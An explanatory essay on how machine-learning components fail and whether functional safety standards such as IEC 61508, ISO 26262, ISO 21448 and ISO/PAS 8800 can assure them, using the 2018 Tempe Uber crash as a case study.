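# How machine-learning systems fail, and whether existing safety standards cover those failures

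## How safety standards work and what changes when a component is learned

A safety standard is a published document that sets out how engineers should look for the ways a product could hurt people, reduce the danger, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Cars, aircraft, factory machines, railway signals and medical devices all have such standards. The committees wrote them for hardware, which wears out, and for software that programmers write line by line to a specification. Many of these products now also contain learned components. A learned component gets its behaviour from a training procedure that fits it to data, and no programmer writes the rules it follows. Engineers use learned components to recognise pedestrians in camera images and to analyse medical scans, but they disagree about whether the existing standards can show that these components are safe.

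### Risk and the safety function

Engineers treat safety as a matter of degree. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, defines harm as injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, so a reactor meltdown, which is rare and catastrophic, can be compared with a car crash, which is common and usually less severe. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, meaning the level that society accepts for a given use. That level differs between a commercial aircraft and the same aircraft in military service, and it changes over time. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted far more risk than any airline could today. This approach has a strong record in aviation. At the 2022 accident rate, a person who took one commercial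 jet flight every day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

A basic guide from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) defines functional safety as the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. One example is a sensor that cuts the power to a motor before its windings overheat. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard but is not part of functional safety.

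The guide's worked example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the machine could cause harm. It might show that the brake has to act once the cover rises 5 millimetres and that the blade has to stop within one second. They then assess the risk by considering how severe an injury could be and how often workers are exposed. A worker could lose a hand or only get a bruise, and may lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The engineers then write down what the safety function must do (cut the power and stop the blade within a second of a 5-millimetre lift) and how reliably it must do so (safety integrity level 2). According to IEC, these requirements "must be fully determined before designing" the system. Much of the later difficulty with learned components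 comes from that condition.

### Integrity levels and their numbers

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade for how reliable a safety function must be. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, has four levels, each with a target range for failures. The range is given in dangerous failures per hour for functions in continuous or frequent use, and as the chance of failing when needed for functions that have to act once a year or less, such as an emergency shutdown.

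| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in | Chance of failure on demand (rare use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

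If workers lift the blade's cover every day, level 2 means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. In the National Academies' examples, traffic lights could need level 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls level 4. The second edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), does not allow claims of a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single system, because its drafters thought relatively complex electronics could not achieve a lower rate at the time.

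### Why assessors judge software by how people made it

The numbers in the table suit parts that wear out. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but an engineer can run a thousand relays, calculate their failure rate, and fit two where one is not reliable enough. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on safety at work, calls these random hardware failures and contrasts them with systematic faults, which are errors in the specification or design that make a system fail under particular combinations of inputs or environmental conditions. Hardwired safety systems fail mostly at random and software mostly through systematic errors, according to TÜV Rheinland's *An introduction to safety-critical software*. Software does not wear out. A bug is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives, so a second computer running the same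 program on the same inputs fails at the same moment as the first.

To decide whether software meets a SIL, assessors audit the work and check that the developers took measures to avoid mistakes. As an interviewee says in Operations Engineer's *Safety all the way through*, "You don't quantify the performance of code." The 2010 text of IEC 61508 acknowledges that nobody can in general put a probability on systematic failures, but it allows developers to claim the target failure rate for a function if they have met all the standard's requirements. The failure rate attached to a piece of SIL 3 software is therefore a convention about the rigour of the work, based on the drafters' industrial experience rather than on measurement.

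Development usually follows the V-model, named after the shape of its diagram. Developers work down the left arm from safety requirements to system design, then to the design of each software module, and finally to the code. They work up the right arm by testing modules alone, then modules together, then the whole system against the safety requirements. Every requirement has an identifier, and developers keep a record that links it to the part of the design that meets it, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. For the blade, the record would link "stop within one second" to a timing budget for the controller, the routine that cuts the motor's power and applies the brake, and a test with a stopwatch. Developers can use the record to find requirements that haven't been implemented and code that no requirement calls for. They also measure how much of the program their tests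 exercise. At the higher levels, they may have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

An independent assessor then judges whether the work meets the standard's objectives. In many industries, the developer presents the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. As the National Academies point out, this argument holds only while the system operates in surroundings similar to those its designers considered.

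### The main documents and their legal force

Many industry standards derive from IEC 61508, though it excludes medical equipment that complies with the IEC 60601 series. ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles and has its own scale, from A to D. Engineers work out the level from how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where that harm could occur, and whether the people involved could still control the situation. DO-178C covers aircraft software and sets out the evidence that developers must produce at each of five levels, which are based on how bad a failure would be for the aircraft.

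ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken. For example, a camera facing a low sun may miss a cyclist even though every part of it works as designed. Engineers call such a limit a functional insufficiency. The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could foresee. The car industry developed it to fill a gap in ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions.

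None of these documents is a law. IEC describes its publications as recommendations and leaves certification to independent bodies. A technical report has less weight than a standard because it gives information and sets no requirements. For example, *CLC IEC/TR 61508-0:2019* (2019), published by the European standards body CENELEC, introduces the concepts of IEC 61508 to newcomers. A standard matters legally when a legislature or regulator gives it a role. Ladkin (2008) explains that English law requires those responsible for a hazard to reduce the risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", and that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether they have met this duty.

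IEC moved the software part of IEC 61508's third edition to formal approval on 1 June 2026. The draft text from BSI, the British standards body, brings some AI techniques into scope, partly on condition that developers meet extra requirements in a companion document.

### How a learned component is made

Take a component that has to find pedestrians in camera images. Developers collect a large set of images, and people label each one with what it contains. The component is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At the start these are arbitrary and so are the answers. The training procedure runs the images through the network, measures how far the answers are from the labels, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this a great many times. If f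 is the network, θ its parameters, and (xᵢ, yᵢ) the n images with their labels, the procedure looks for the θ that makes the average loss small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ loss( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

When the loss stops falling, developers usually freeze the parameters, test the network on images held back from training, and install it. The National Academies note that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and even a loss of zero would not guarantee correct results on the images the component receives in use.

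With a learned component, developers can still write a requirement at the top of the V-model, for example that the car shall detect an adult pedestrian at 80 metres in daylight. But they cannot refine it into code, because nobody can write out which arrangements of pixels are a pedestrian, so they train the component on labelled images instead. These images only partly replace the missing specification, since they give the right answer only for the cases somebody happened to collect. The National Academies observe that many projects reuse data gathered for other purposes, which makes it hard to tell what the data cover.

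Checks that depend on a written specification are much less effective when a component is learned. A reviewer can trace to requirements both the program that trained the network and the short, conventional program that does its arithmetic, but no requirement explains why one parameter among forty million has the value 0.0312. Measuring how much code the tests exercise also reveals little, since a single test image can run through nearly every line. The National Academies therefore judged that existing methods for guarding against systematic faults are not generally compatible with techniques that "are not specification driven".

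A trained network also doesn't fit neatly into the division between random and systematic failure. Its errors are systematic, because a network with fixed parameters does not wear out and in principle gives the same answer to the same image in every car of a fleet. Yet developers find those errors by counting them on a test set, as engineers do with random failures in relays. The National Academies compare a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with failure rates below 10⁻⁹ for critical subsystems. They call the ImageNet rate excellent, but consider it essentially impossible to close the gap by statistical learning alone.

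That comparison mixes units. One number is a rate of wrong labels per picture, the other is a rate of dangerous failures over time, and most wrong labels cause no harm. The difficulty remains after converting the units. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if one picture in a billion led to harm, the rate would be 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1. The solution is to design the rest of the system so that one wrongly labelled picture cannot cause harm, but whether that can be done reliably is one of the main points in dispute.

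### The Tempe crash of 2018

Three types of failure recur in the debate about learned components, and all three appear in one accident: brittleness, missing context and automation bias. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car ran a developmental system, and Uber had changed the main design choices by the time it resumed testing that December. The accident remains useful to study because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents and does not assign blame, published a detailed analysis of it. The sequence of events below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

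| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
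| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software failed to predict her path because of two design choices. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new, so it had no record of movement to show that she was crossing. It also predicted each object's path from the usual goal of its class, so it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a lane to follow the lane and an unknown object to stay still. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that one of them would cross only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

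The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, as designed, held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The software did not warn the operator during the pause. When the pause ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

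Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

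The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. This was a functional insufficiency, which a standard covering only malfunctions would have done little to address.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance, often without warning, under conditions that differ from training. The flickering classifications look like an example, since a person on foot beside a bicycle, at night and between crossings, fits none of the usual categories well. The lack of warning is documented, but a gap in the training data is only a plausible inference, because NTSB's account of the perception software describes what it did and not what data it was trained on.

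Missing context is the lack of background facts or understanding that would show a person that an output is wrong for the situation. Anyone watching the road would have known that an object that had been moving across it for several seconds was not standing still, however the software classified it, and that people cross where there is no crosswalk. The omission of midblock crossing was a design choice, not a fault of machine learning, and the IEC's 2004 guide already lists omissions in the safety requirements among the sources of dangerous failure. Uber also knew about the hazard. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. An ordinary hazard analysis, done properly, should have caught this hazard. After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and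 to keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software, which also classified the woman correctly, began to brake more than four seconds before the point of impact.

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow an automated system's output, or its lack of an alert, against other evidence. NTSB uses a related term, automation complacency, for poor monitoring of a system that seldom fails. Uber's last safeguard was the operator in the driver's seat, who had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Her phone was streaming a television show. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there again 6 seconds before the impact and kept looking for 5 seconds. NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to see the pedestrian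 and respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also cited research showing that people detect failures less well the more rarely a system fails, so making an automated driver more reliable can make its supervisor worse at catching the failures that remain.

Uber set the conditions the operator worked in. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed video from the driver-facing camera. Uber also had no safety division and no formal safety plan. NTSB listed these failings of oversight and risk assessment as contributing causes and traced them to an inadequate safety culture. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) overstates this finding by reporting the safety culture as the official cause. The paper is still right that a test vehicle is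 expected to fail, so safety depends on whether the measures around it work.

No federal rule required Uber to show that they did. The US road-safety regulator sets binding standards for new vehicles, but when the NTSB reported in November 2019, the regulator had none for automated driving or automatic emergency braking. It had published guidance with twelve safety elements and invited developers to submit self-assessments, but submission was voluntary and the agency would not approve or reject them. Arizona required a written statement of compliance only from companies testing cars with nobody inside.

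## The view that existing standards are enough

Some evidence from Tempe favours the view that engineers need no new standard for learned components, since an ordinary hazard analysis should have caught the hazard. On this view, engineers should apply existing standards and keep a learned component out of any safety function for which they cannot assure it. Few people hold the view without reservations. The regulators, committees and companies discussed here each defend part of it, and several also name something missing.

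### A risk target that leaves the means open

Engineers who follow functional safety standards set the tolerable risk before they choose the technology. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) keeps this order for AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). According to the report, a system needs the same level of functional safety whether or not it uses AI. If the rotating blade described earlier needs a level 2 safety function, it still needs one when a neural network replaces the sensor on the cover.

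In some standards, even the detailed requirements don't depend on a particular technology. TR 5469 gives the example of IEC 61496, which covers sensors that protect people from machines. It breaks person detection down into measurable parts, such as a certain number of pixels that must return a value within a stated tolerance. Developers can meet the requirement with or without a neural network. TR 5469 describes a requirement to detect every pedestrian on a road as harder to specify this way, because it is difficult to define all the cases, such as a person in a wheelchair. The risk target is technology-neutral in both examples, but only the machine sensor has a requirement precise enough to test against.

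ISO 26262 is harder to call neutral, because one of its ratings, controllability, assumes a driver who can react in time to avoid harm. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that engineers cannot apply this rating directly to a car with no driver. They still want to keep the standard, and propose rating how reliably the car can hand control to a fallback system in time and how well people nearby can anticipate what the car will do.

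Developers would then compare the fallback rating they designed for with the one they can demonstrate in particular conditions. A car designed to pull onto the shoulder might get a worse rating on roads where the shoulder is often blocked. Its developers would have to qualify their claim, gather more evidence or keep the car off those roads. The proposal suggests that the framework can extend to a case its drafters did not plan for, though Shinde and colleagues leave others to set the thresholds between ratings.

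### An unreliable part in a safe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents in software-controlled systems, treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers. The same component can be harmless in one design and lethal in another. This seems to imply that a system can be safe with an unreliable learned component, as long as another part carries out the safety function. But Leveson also finds that accidents can happen even when every component meets its requirements, because of how the components interact.

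The arithmetic can be very favourable. Suppose a learned controller moves a factory robot, and a conventional safety function stops the arm whenever it leaves a permitted zone. If the controller makes d dangerous mistakes a year and the stop fails with probability p each time, the expected number of accidents a year is

h = d × p

If the controller makes one dangerous mistake a year and the stop is on the boundary between levels 2 and 3 (p = 1/1,000), the factory can expect one accident in 1,000 years. If the controller makes a mistake every few minutes, the stop is in frequent use, and the accident rate is roughly the rate at which the stop breaks down, since a mistake soon follows any breakdown. At level 3 that rate is less than 10⁻⁷ per hour, however bad the controller is. Engineers can do this calculation without knowing anything about the neural network, but they need to know that the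 stop recognises every dangerous state and does not fail for the same reasons as the controller.

Existing documents already describe such designs. The scope of TR 5469 includes conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. TR 5469 also allows engineers to use existing risk-reduction concepts where the AI is not part of a safety function and is separated enough that it cannot affect one. IEC (2000), a guide to techniques, describes a "safety bag", a monitor that runs on an independent computer and follows a different specification. The monitor only has to ensure that the main computer takes "safe, not necessarily correct, actions".

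IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, encourages developers to separate the software items that safe operation depends on. Developers may use any mechanism that stops one item from harming another. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, extends this provision to learned components in *Mitigating AI/ML Risks in Safety-Critical Software*. It recommends containing them in their own domain and building the conventional software to reduce the risk from their output. LDRA's *How Software Segregation Minimizes the Impact of AI/ML on Safety-Critical Software* adds that developers already know how to check data from an untrusted source.

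Separating components can stop a faulty one from overwriting another's memory or using up its processor time. It is less effective against a wrong answer that looks normal. Suppose a learned component recommends insulin doses, and a conventional program rejects any dose above a fixed maximum. The program blocks a tenfold overdose but allows a dose under the maximum that is still too high for a patient who has skipped a meal.

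### Harm without malfunction: the method of ISO 21448

TR 5469 lists ISO 21448 among the existing standards with content on AI, and one annex of ISO 21448 deals with machine learning. Developers who follow ISO 21448 sort driving scenarios by whether they know about the scenario and whether the car behaves hazardously in it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: developers have shown that the car copes | Area 2: developers know of the problem and have to reduce the risk |
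| **Unknown** | Area 4: the car would cope, but nobody has checked | Area 3: the car would fail, and nobody knows |

Developers aim to shrink areas 2 and 3 until the remaining risk meets a criterion they set in advance, for example that the car causes no more injuries than a careful human driver would.

Developers begin by describing the function, its limits and its operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions (place, weather, speed, users) in which it has to work. They ask what harm it could cause even when nothing is broken. Then they search for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn a weakness into hazardous behaviour. In the earlier camera example, the weakness is that glare hides part of the image, the triggering condition is a low sun ahead of the car, and the hazardous behaviour is that the car does not brake for a cyclist. Developers could add a radar, make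 the car slow down in glare, or exclude those conditions from its operational design domain. They then test the scenario again, and if the car handles it safely, the scenario moves from area 2 to area 1.

Developers can't write tests for the scenarios in area 3, because nobody has thought of them yet. Instead, they search for them by driving long distances on public roads and varying the conditions at random in simulation. If a test car fails to brake because sunlight is reflecting off a wet road, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and the developers can deal with it as they did with the low sun. They stop searching when they have met a target for the amount of validation and the results satisfy their criterion. After release they keep monitoring the cars, since new scenarios will turn up.

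This method suits learned components because developers only have to find the conditions in which the network misses cyclists, without tracing the failure to a parameter. It would also have suited the Tempe case. Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks, so that scenario belonged among the known ones, and testing it could have exposed the software's failure to predict the woman's path.

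ISO 21448 is weakest on hazardous scenarios that developers have not identified. Developers can sample these through test driving but cannot measure them directly, so their safety claim depends on how closely the test driving resembles the driving that follows. The standard is also weak evidence that nothing new is needed, because the car industry had to write it to fill a gap, and it applies only to road vehicles.

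### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

A defender of the existing standards can also argue that they already restrict learned components that nobody can assure. The usual evidence is one line in a table of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general standard. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, takes this line to mean that the standard does not recommend AI above SIL 1, but the entry is narrower than that.

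The text from IEC (1997) includes "Artificial intelligence - fault correction" in a table of techniques for designing software architecture. The neighbouring entries are mostly ways to cope with faults while a program is running, such as retrying an operation or returning to an earlier state. The table makes no recommendation for or against the technique at level 1, but marks it NR, "positively not recommended", at levels 2 to 4. A developer can still use it at those levels, but has to explain why during safety planning and get the assessor's agreement. The 2010 edition kept the entry.

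The IEC guide shows that the drafters had in mind AI systems that forecast faults from trends, correct them and support maintenance, using rules that "might be derived directly from the specifications". The guide's two references date from 1986 and 1989, and one is a book on expert systems, which apply rules that people wrote. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, doesn't correct faults, and nobody derived its behaviour from a specification.

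The rest of the tables are a bigger obstacle to learned components than this entry. IEC highly recommends structured design methods at every level and, from level 2 upwards, static analysis, which means examining a program without running it. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to give reasons that the assessor accepts, and a neural network could require many such exceptions. The existing standard therefore restricts learned components, but largely through an assessor's judgement.

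IEC is reviewing the fault-correction entry, according to TR 5469. The draft third edition from BSI applies on its own to "class I" software, but to "class II" software only together with extra requirements in a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. TR 5469 defines class I as AI that developers can build and review under existing standards. The code libraries that run a neural network can fall into this class. The trained model more likely belongs to class II, which needs additional methods, or to class III, for which the drafters knew of no adequate methods in 2024. Under this scheme, existing standards are enough for the parts of a learned component that resemble ordinary software.

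### The FAA's 2024 roadmap

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, set out a detailed official version of this view in July 2024. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* adopts the principle of using existing requirements and methods for AI "except where they are found to be inadequate". A slide in the agency's *AI Work Progress in Air Safety* (2024) shortens this to "Use as much existing regulation as possible".

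The FAA distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in flight. It expects its existing rules on aircraft systems to be adequate for the first kind. Those rules require the manufacturer to show that a system performs its intended function and does not introduce an unacceptable hazard, but they don't prescribe how to show it. The agency also keeps the existing process for deciding how rigorously developers must work. It wants engineers to treat problems between pilots and automation as ordinary human-factors problems unless AI adds a new risk. It rejects the idea of AI as a "copilot" because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and maintain the system.

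Aviation offers a partial precedent. According to the FAA, the latest standards for collision-avoidance equipment replaced hand-designed logic with risk models that engineers developed through machine learning. These models are only loosely comparable to image-recognition systems. They use a few quantities, such as relative altitude, so engineers can examine them far more thoroughly than a network that processes camera images.

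The FAA concedes that its guidance on software and complex hardware is inadequate for learned components. One reason, described earlier, is that nobody can trace a network's parameters to requirements. Failure analysis is also difficult because engineers may be unable to identify how the network could misbehave. The agency considers the largest challenge to be "innocuity", the assurance that nothing in the system beyond its required behaviour has unacceptable effects.

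To fill these gaps, the FAA plans supplementary guidance that starts with low-risk functions. Until then, it agrees on criteria with each company for each project. In 2024, it thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years. AI that keeps learning in flight, which the agency made a lower priority, may need new regulations. The roadmap is good evidence that the legal requirements can stay as they are, but it also suggests that the technical guidance beneath them needs to change.

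### A railway committee declines to add requirements

A European committee took a similar position in April 2026 with a draft amendment to EN 50716, the software standard for railways. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, the draft adds no new technical requirements. It specifies that the standard's table entry on AI and machine learning concerns software that performs railway functions and does not apply directly to tools that help programmers write code. The committee reasoned that less restrictive provisions were hard to justify because no mature and widely accepted standard exists for verifying AI in safety-critical systems.

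The committee also lists problems that it is not yet confident anyone can solve: showing that the training data are complete and accurate enough, verifying the trained software, checking that it has learned the correct function, and dealing with deliberate attacks and with networks that do not model cause and effect. It expects existing techniques to need supplements that cover training. It is leaving the standard unchanged because the methods are immature, which is a weaker position than believing that the standard can already assure a learned component. An assessor could use EN 50716 to refuse a learned component in a signalling system, but would find little guidance in it on how to approve one.

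### Conditions the view depends on

The argument from the whole system works only if developers limit the conditions of use. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) considers that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. He sees part of the challenge as encapsulating such software in a system that stays safe. He describes NASA flights in the early 2000s that used a neural network to help a pilot control a modified F-15 fighter after the loss of some control surfaces. A human pilot was on board, and the aircraft flew over sparsely populated desert. Early off-road races for driverless vehicles also took place away from people, a separation that cars on public streets lack. No vehicle finished the first race, in 2004, but a vehicle that fails on an empty course need not hurt anyone.

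The safeguards also have to be independent. The robot calculation assumed that the stop fails once in 1,000 times regardless of what the controller does. If both depend on the same camera, glare can make both fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one dangerous mistake in ten happens in conditions that also disable the stop, the expected accident rate rises from one in 1,000 years to about one in ten years. Safeguards can also interfere with each other, as the two sets of radar could on the Tempe car.

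Where no automatic safeguard can judge the output, a person has to catch the error. Ladkin notes that researchers have studied the weaknesses of relying on people in this way for decades. He cites at least two fatal crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, failed to recognise an obstacle and the driver did not react. Relying on the driver also affects the integrity levels that engineers assign under ISO 26262. If they rate a hazard as easy to control but the driver is not watching the road, the safety function's level will be too low.

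## The view that existing standards need machine-learning supplements

Much of the current standards work on learned components takes a middle position, keeping the existing hazard analysis, integrity levels and outline of the V-model and adding requirements for the steps that training has replaced. The FAA's planned guidance and the companion document to IEC 61508 are both supplements of this kind. The argument for them starts with engineers who checked existing standards item by item to see what still works on a trained network.

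### How much of ISO 26262 transfers

Part 6 of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, recommends techniques for developing software. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) counted 75 of them, including 34 that apply to software units, the smallest parts that developers build and test separately. Salay and colleagues judged whether each would work if the unit were a learned component and programmers still wrote the architecture around it.

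Some techniques work unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a closed box. Testers can feed extreme values to a network as easily as to a program. They can also inject faults by breaking links or changing parameters at random. Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, reviewers follow a program's logic step by step, which they can't do directly with a neural network. About 40 percent of the unit-level techniques do not apply. One is the rule against using a variable name more than once, which makes code easier to check but has no counterpart in a trained network.

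That percentage roughly indicates how much protection developers lose. Some of the rules prevent mistakes that only programmers make, so they aren't needed when nobody writes the code. Salay and colleagues also note that the rules favour languages such as C and are awkward for other mature styles of programming. However, most of the highly recommended techniques that transfer unchanged belong to the lower integrity levels, so less of the standard still applies where the risk is highest.

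A year later, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, separated two causes of the problem. One is that nobody can write a complete specification for a task such as recognising pedestrians. The other is that people can't interpret what the network has learned. This time they counted 83 methods and calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing would survive each loss. For integrity level a, the score is

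S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

R is 1 if the standard recommends method m at that level and 2 if it highly recommends it. C is 1 if developers can still use the method and 0 if they can't. The table shows the average over the four levels.

| | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

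Opacity in a network barely affects testing, because testers only need to know the right answer, but it cuts the score for verification, which includes reviews and analysis of the design, by three quarters. A pedestrian detector has neither a full specification nor a readable design, so a method is useful only if it works without both. The detector's scores can therefore be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. These scores count recommended methods, and nobody has shown that they track the number of dangerous faults developers would catch.

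Salay and colleagues argued that perception may need machine learning because people recognise categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, so it may be impossible to specify by rules alone. They wanted ISO 26262 to accept partial specifications for such tasks. For example, developers can filter out false detections by requiring that a pedestrian be less than 9 feet tall. They also recommended requirements for training data, and backup mechanisms at high integrity levels, where they doubted that better data alone could make errors rare enough. They advised against letting one network turn raw camera images into steering commands, because the standard assumes separate units with stable functions, and retraining can rearrange everything inside the network.

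They did think the existing failure analysis still applied, because a fault in a network, however it enters, produces a wrong output for some input, as most software failures do. The FAA is less confident, since engineers may be unable to identify how a network could misbehave. The two judgements are compatible. Engineers know what kind of failure to expect from a pedestrian detector, but they don't know which pedestrians it will miss.

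### The missing link in aviation

Aviation engineers found a similar problem in their standards. SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is a statement of concerns that compares the standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems with the way developers build learned components. The committee wanted to establish why, in SAE International's words, existing standards ["cannot be reliably used"] for learned components.

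*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by the same SAE International and EUROCAE committee, summarises the main concern, which is that people cannot directly understand the detailed design that training produces or trace it to what the aircraft needs. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes DO-178's shortcomings to the change from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

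So many techniques fail together because traceability is lost. Developers can no longer find unwanted functions by looking for code that no requirement calls for, which makes it harder to show what the FAA calls innocuity. Extra testing can show that a network detects runways, but it is much less suited to showing that the network has learned nothing else that matters.

### Changes to the engineering process

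The National Academies looked at several industries and concluded that the V-model itself has to change. Their 2025 report describes one promising approach, scenario-driven development. Engineers divide the system's operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk or merging onto an expressway. For each scenario and each learned component, they specify how much training data they need and how the data must vary.

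To set those amounts, developers train the component on increasing quantities of data and plot its accuracy. They extend the curve to estimate how much data a given accuracy would require. They then choose a target accuracy that balances the cost of more data against the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system. A separate team decides what verification data it needs and collects it. If one team collected both sets, a type of pedestrian missing from the training images could easily be missing from the test images too.

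Ordinary training reduces a model's average error, which can be low even if the model always fails in a rare scenario. If 1 percent of the pedestrians in a dataset use wheelchairs, a detector that misses all of them can still find 99 percent of pedestrians. Setting targets for each scenario corrects this weakness. Developers can give errors in dangerous scenarios more weight during training and check the accuracy in each scenario separately.

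The National Academies also want learned components to output uncertainty estimates that engineers have checked. If a component assigns a probability of 0.99 to a pedestrian going next to one of a set of places, the pedestrian should go to one of them 99 percent of the time. The car can then respond to the uncertainty, for example by slowing down until it has a better view. Testers should also look for accidental shortcuts the component has learned. A system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background, which testers could have discovered by changing the backgrounds. After release, engineers need a process for noticing new kinds of object, collecting data on them and retraining the component.

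Much of this could go into a supplement, but two of the findings are harder to turn into requirements. Detecting new kinds of object depends on assumptions about the training data that nobody can check before the system is in use. The National Academies also find that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events. They conclude that developers must redesign the components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the conditions of use. Requiring that accuracy would not give developers a training method that achieves it, so their report is largely a research agenda.

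### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO published the car industry's supplement, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800), in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish before it has agreement on a full standard. It adapts ISO 26262 to deal with malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 to deal with functional insufficiencies. It also covers uses of AI outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance. Engineers still carry out the hazard analysis for the whole vehicle under the older standards, and for some simple AI techniques they need only ISO 26262.

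Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, show how ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 divide the work on a component that estimates how full a car's battery is. A wrong estimate could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, to a runaway rise in temperature. They put a conventional monitor beside the neural network to block its output when the battery's voltage or temperature indicates danger. Assessors would judge the monitor under ISO 26262 and the trained network under ISO/PAS 8800. If the monitor can't catch every kind of failure, such as an estimate that gets stuck at a plausible value, the network must still meet some of the safety requirements itself.

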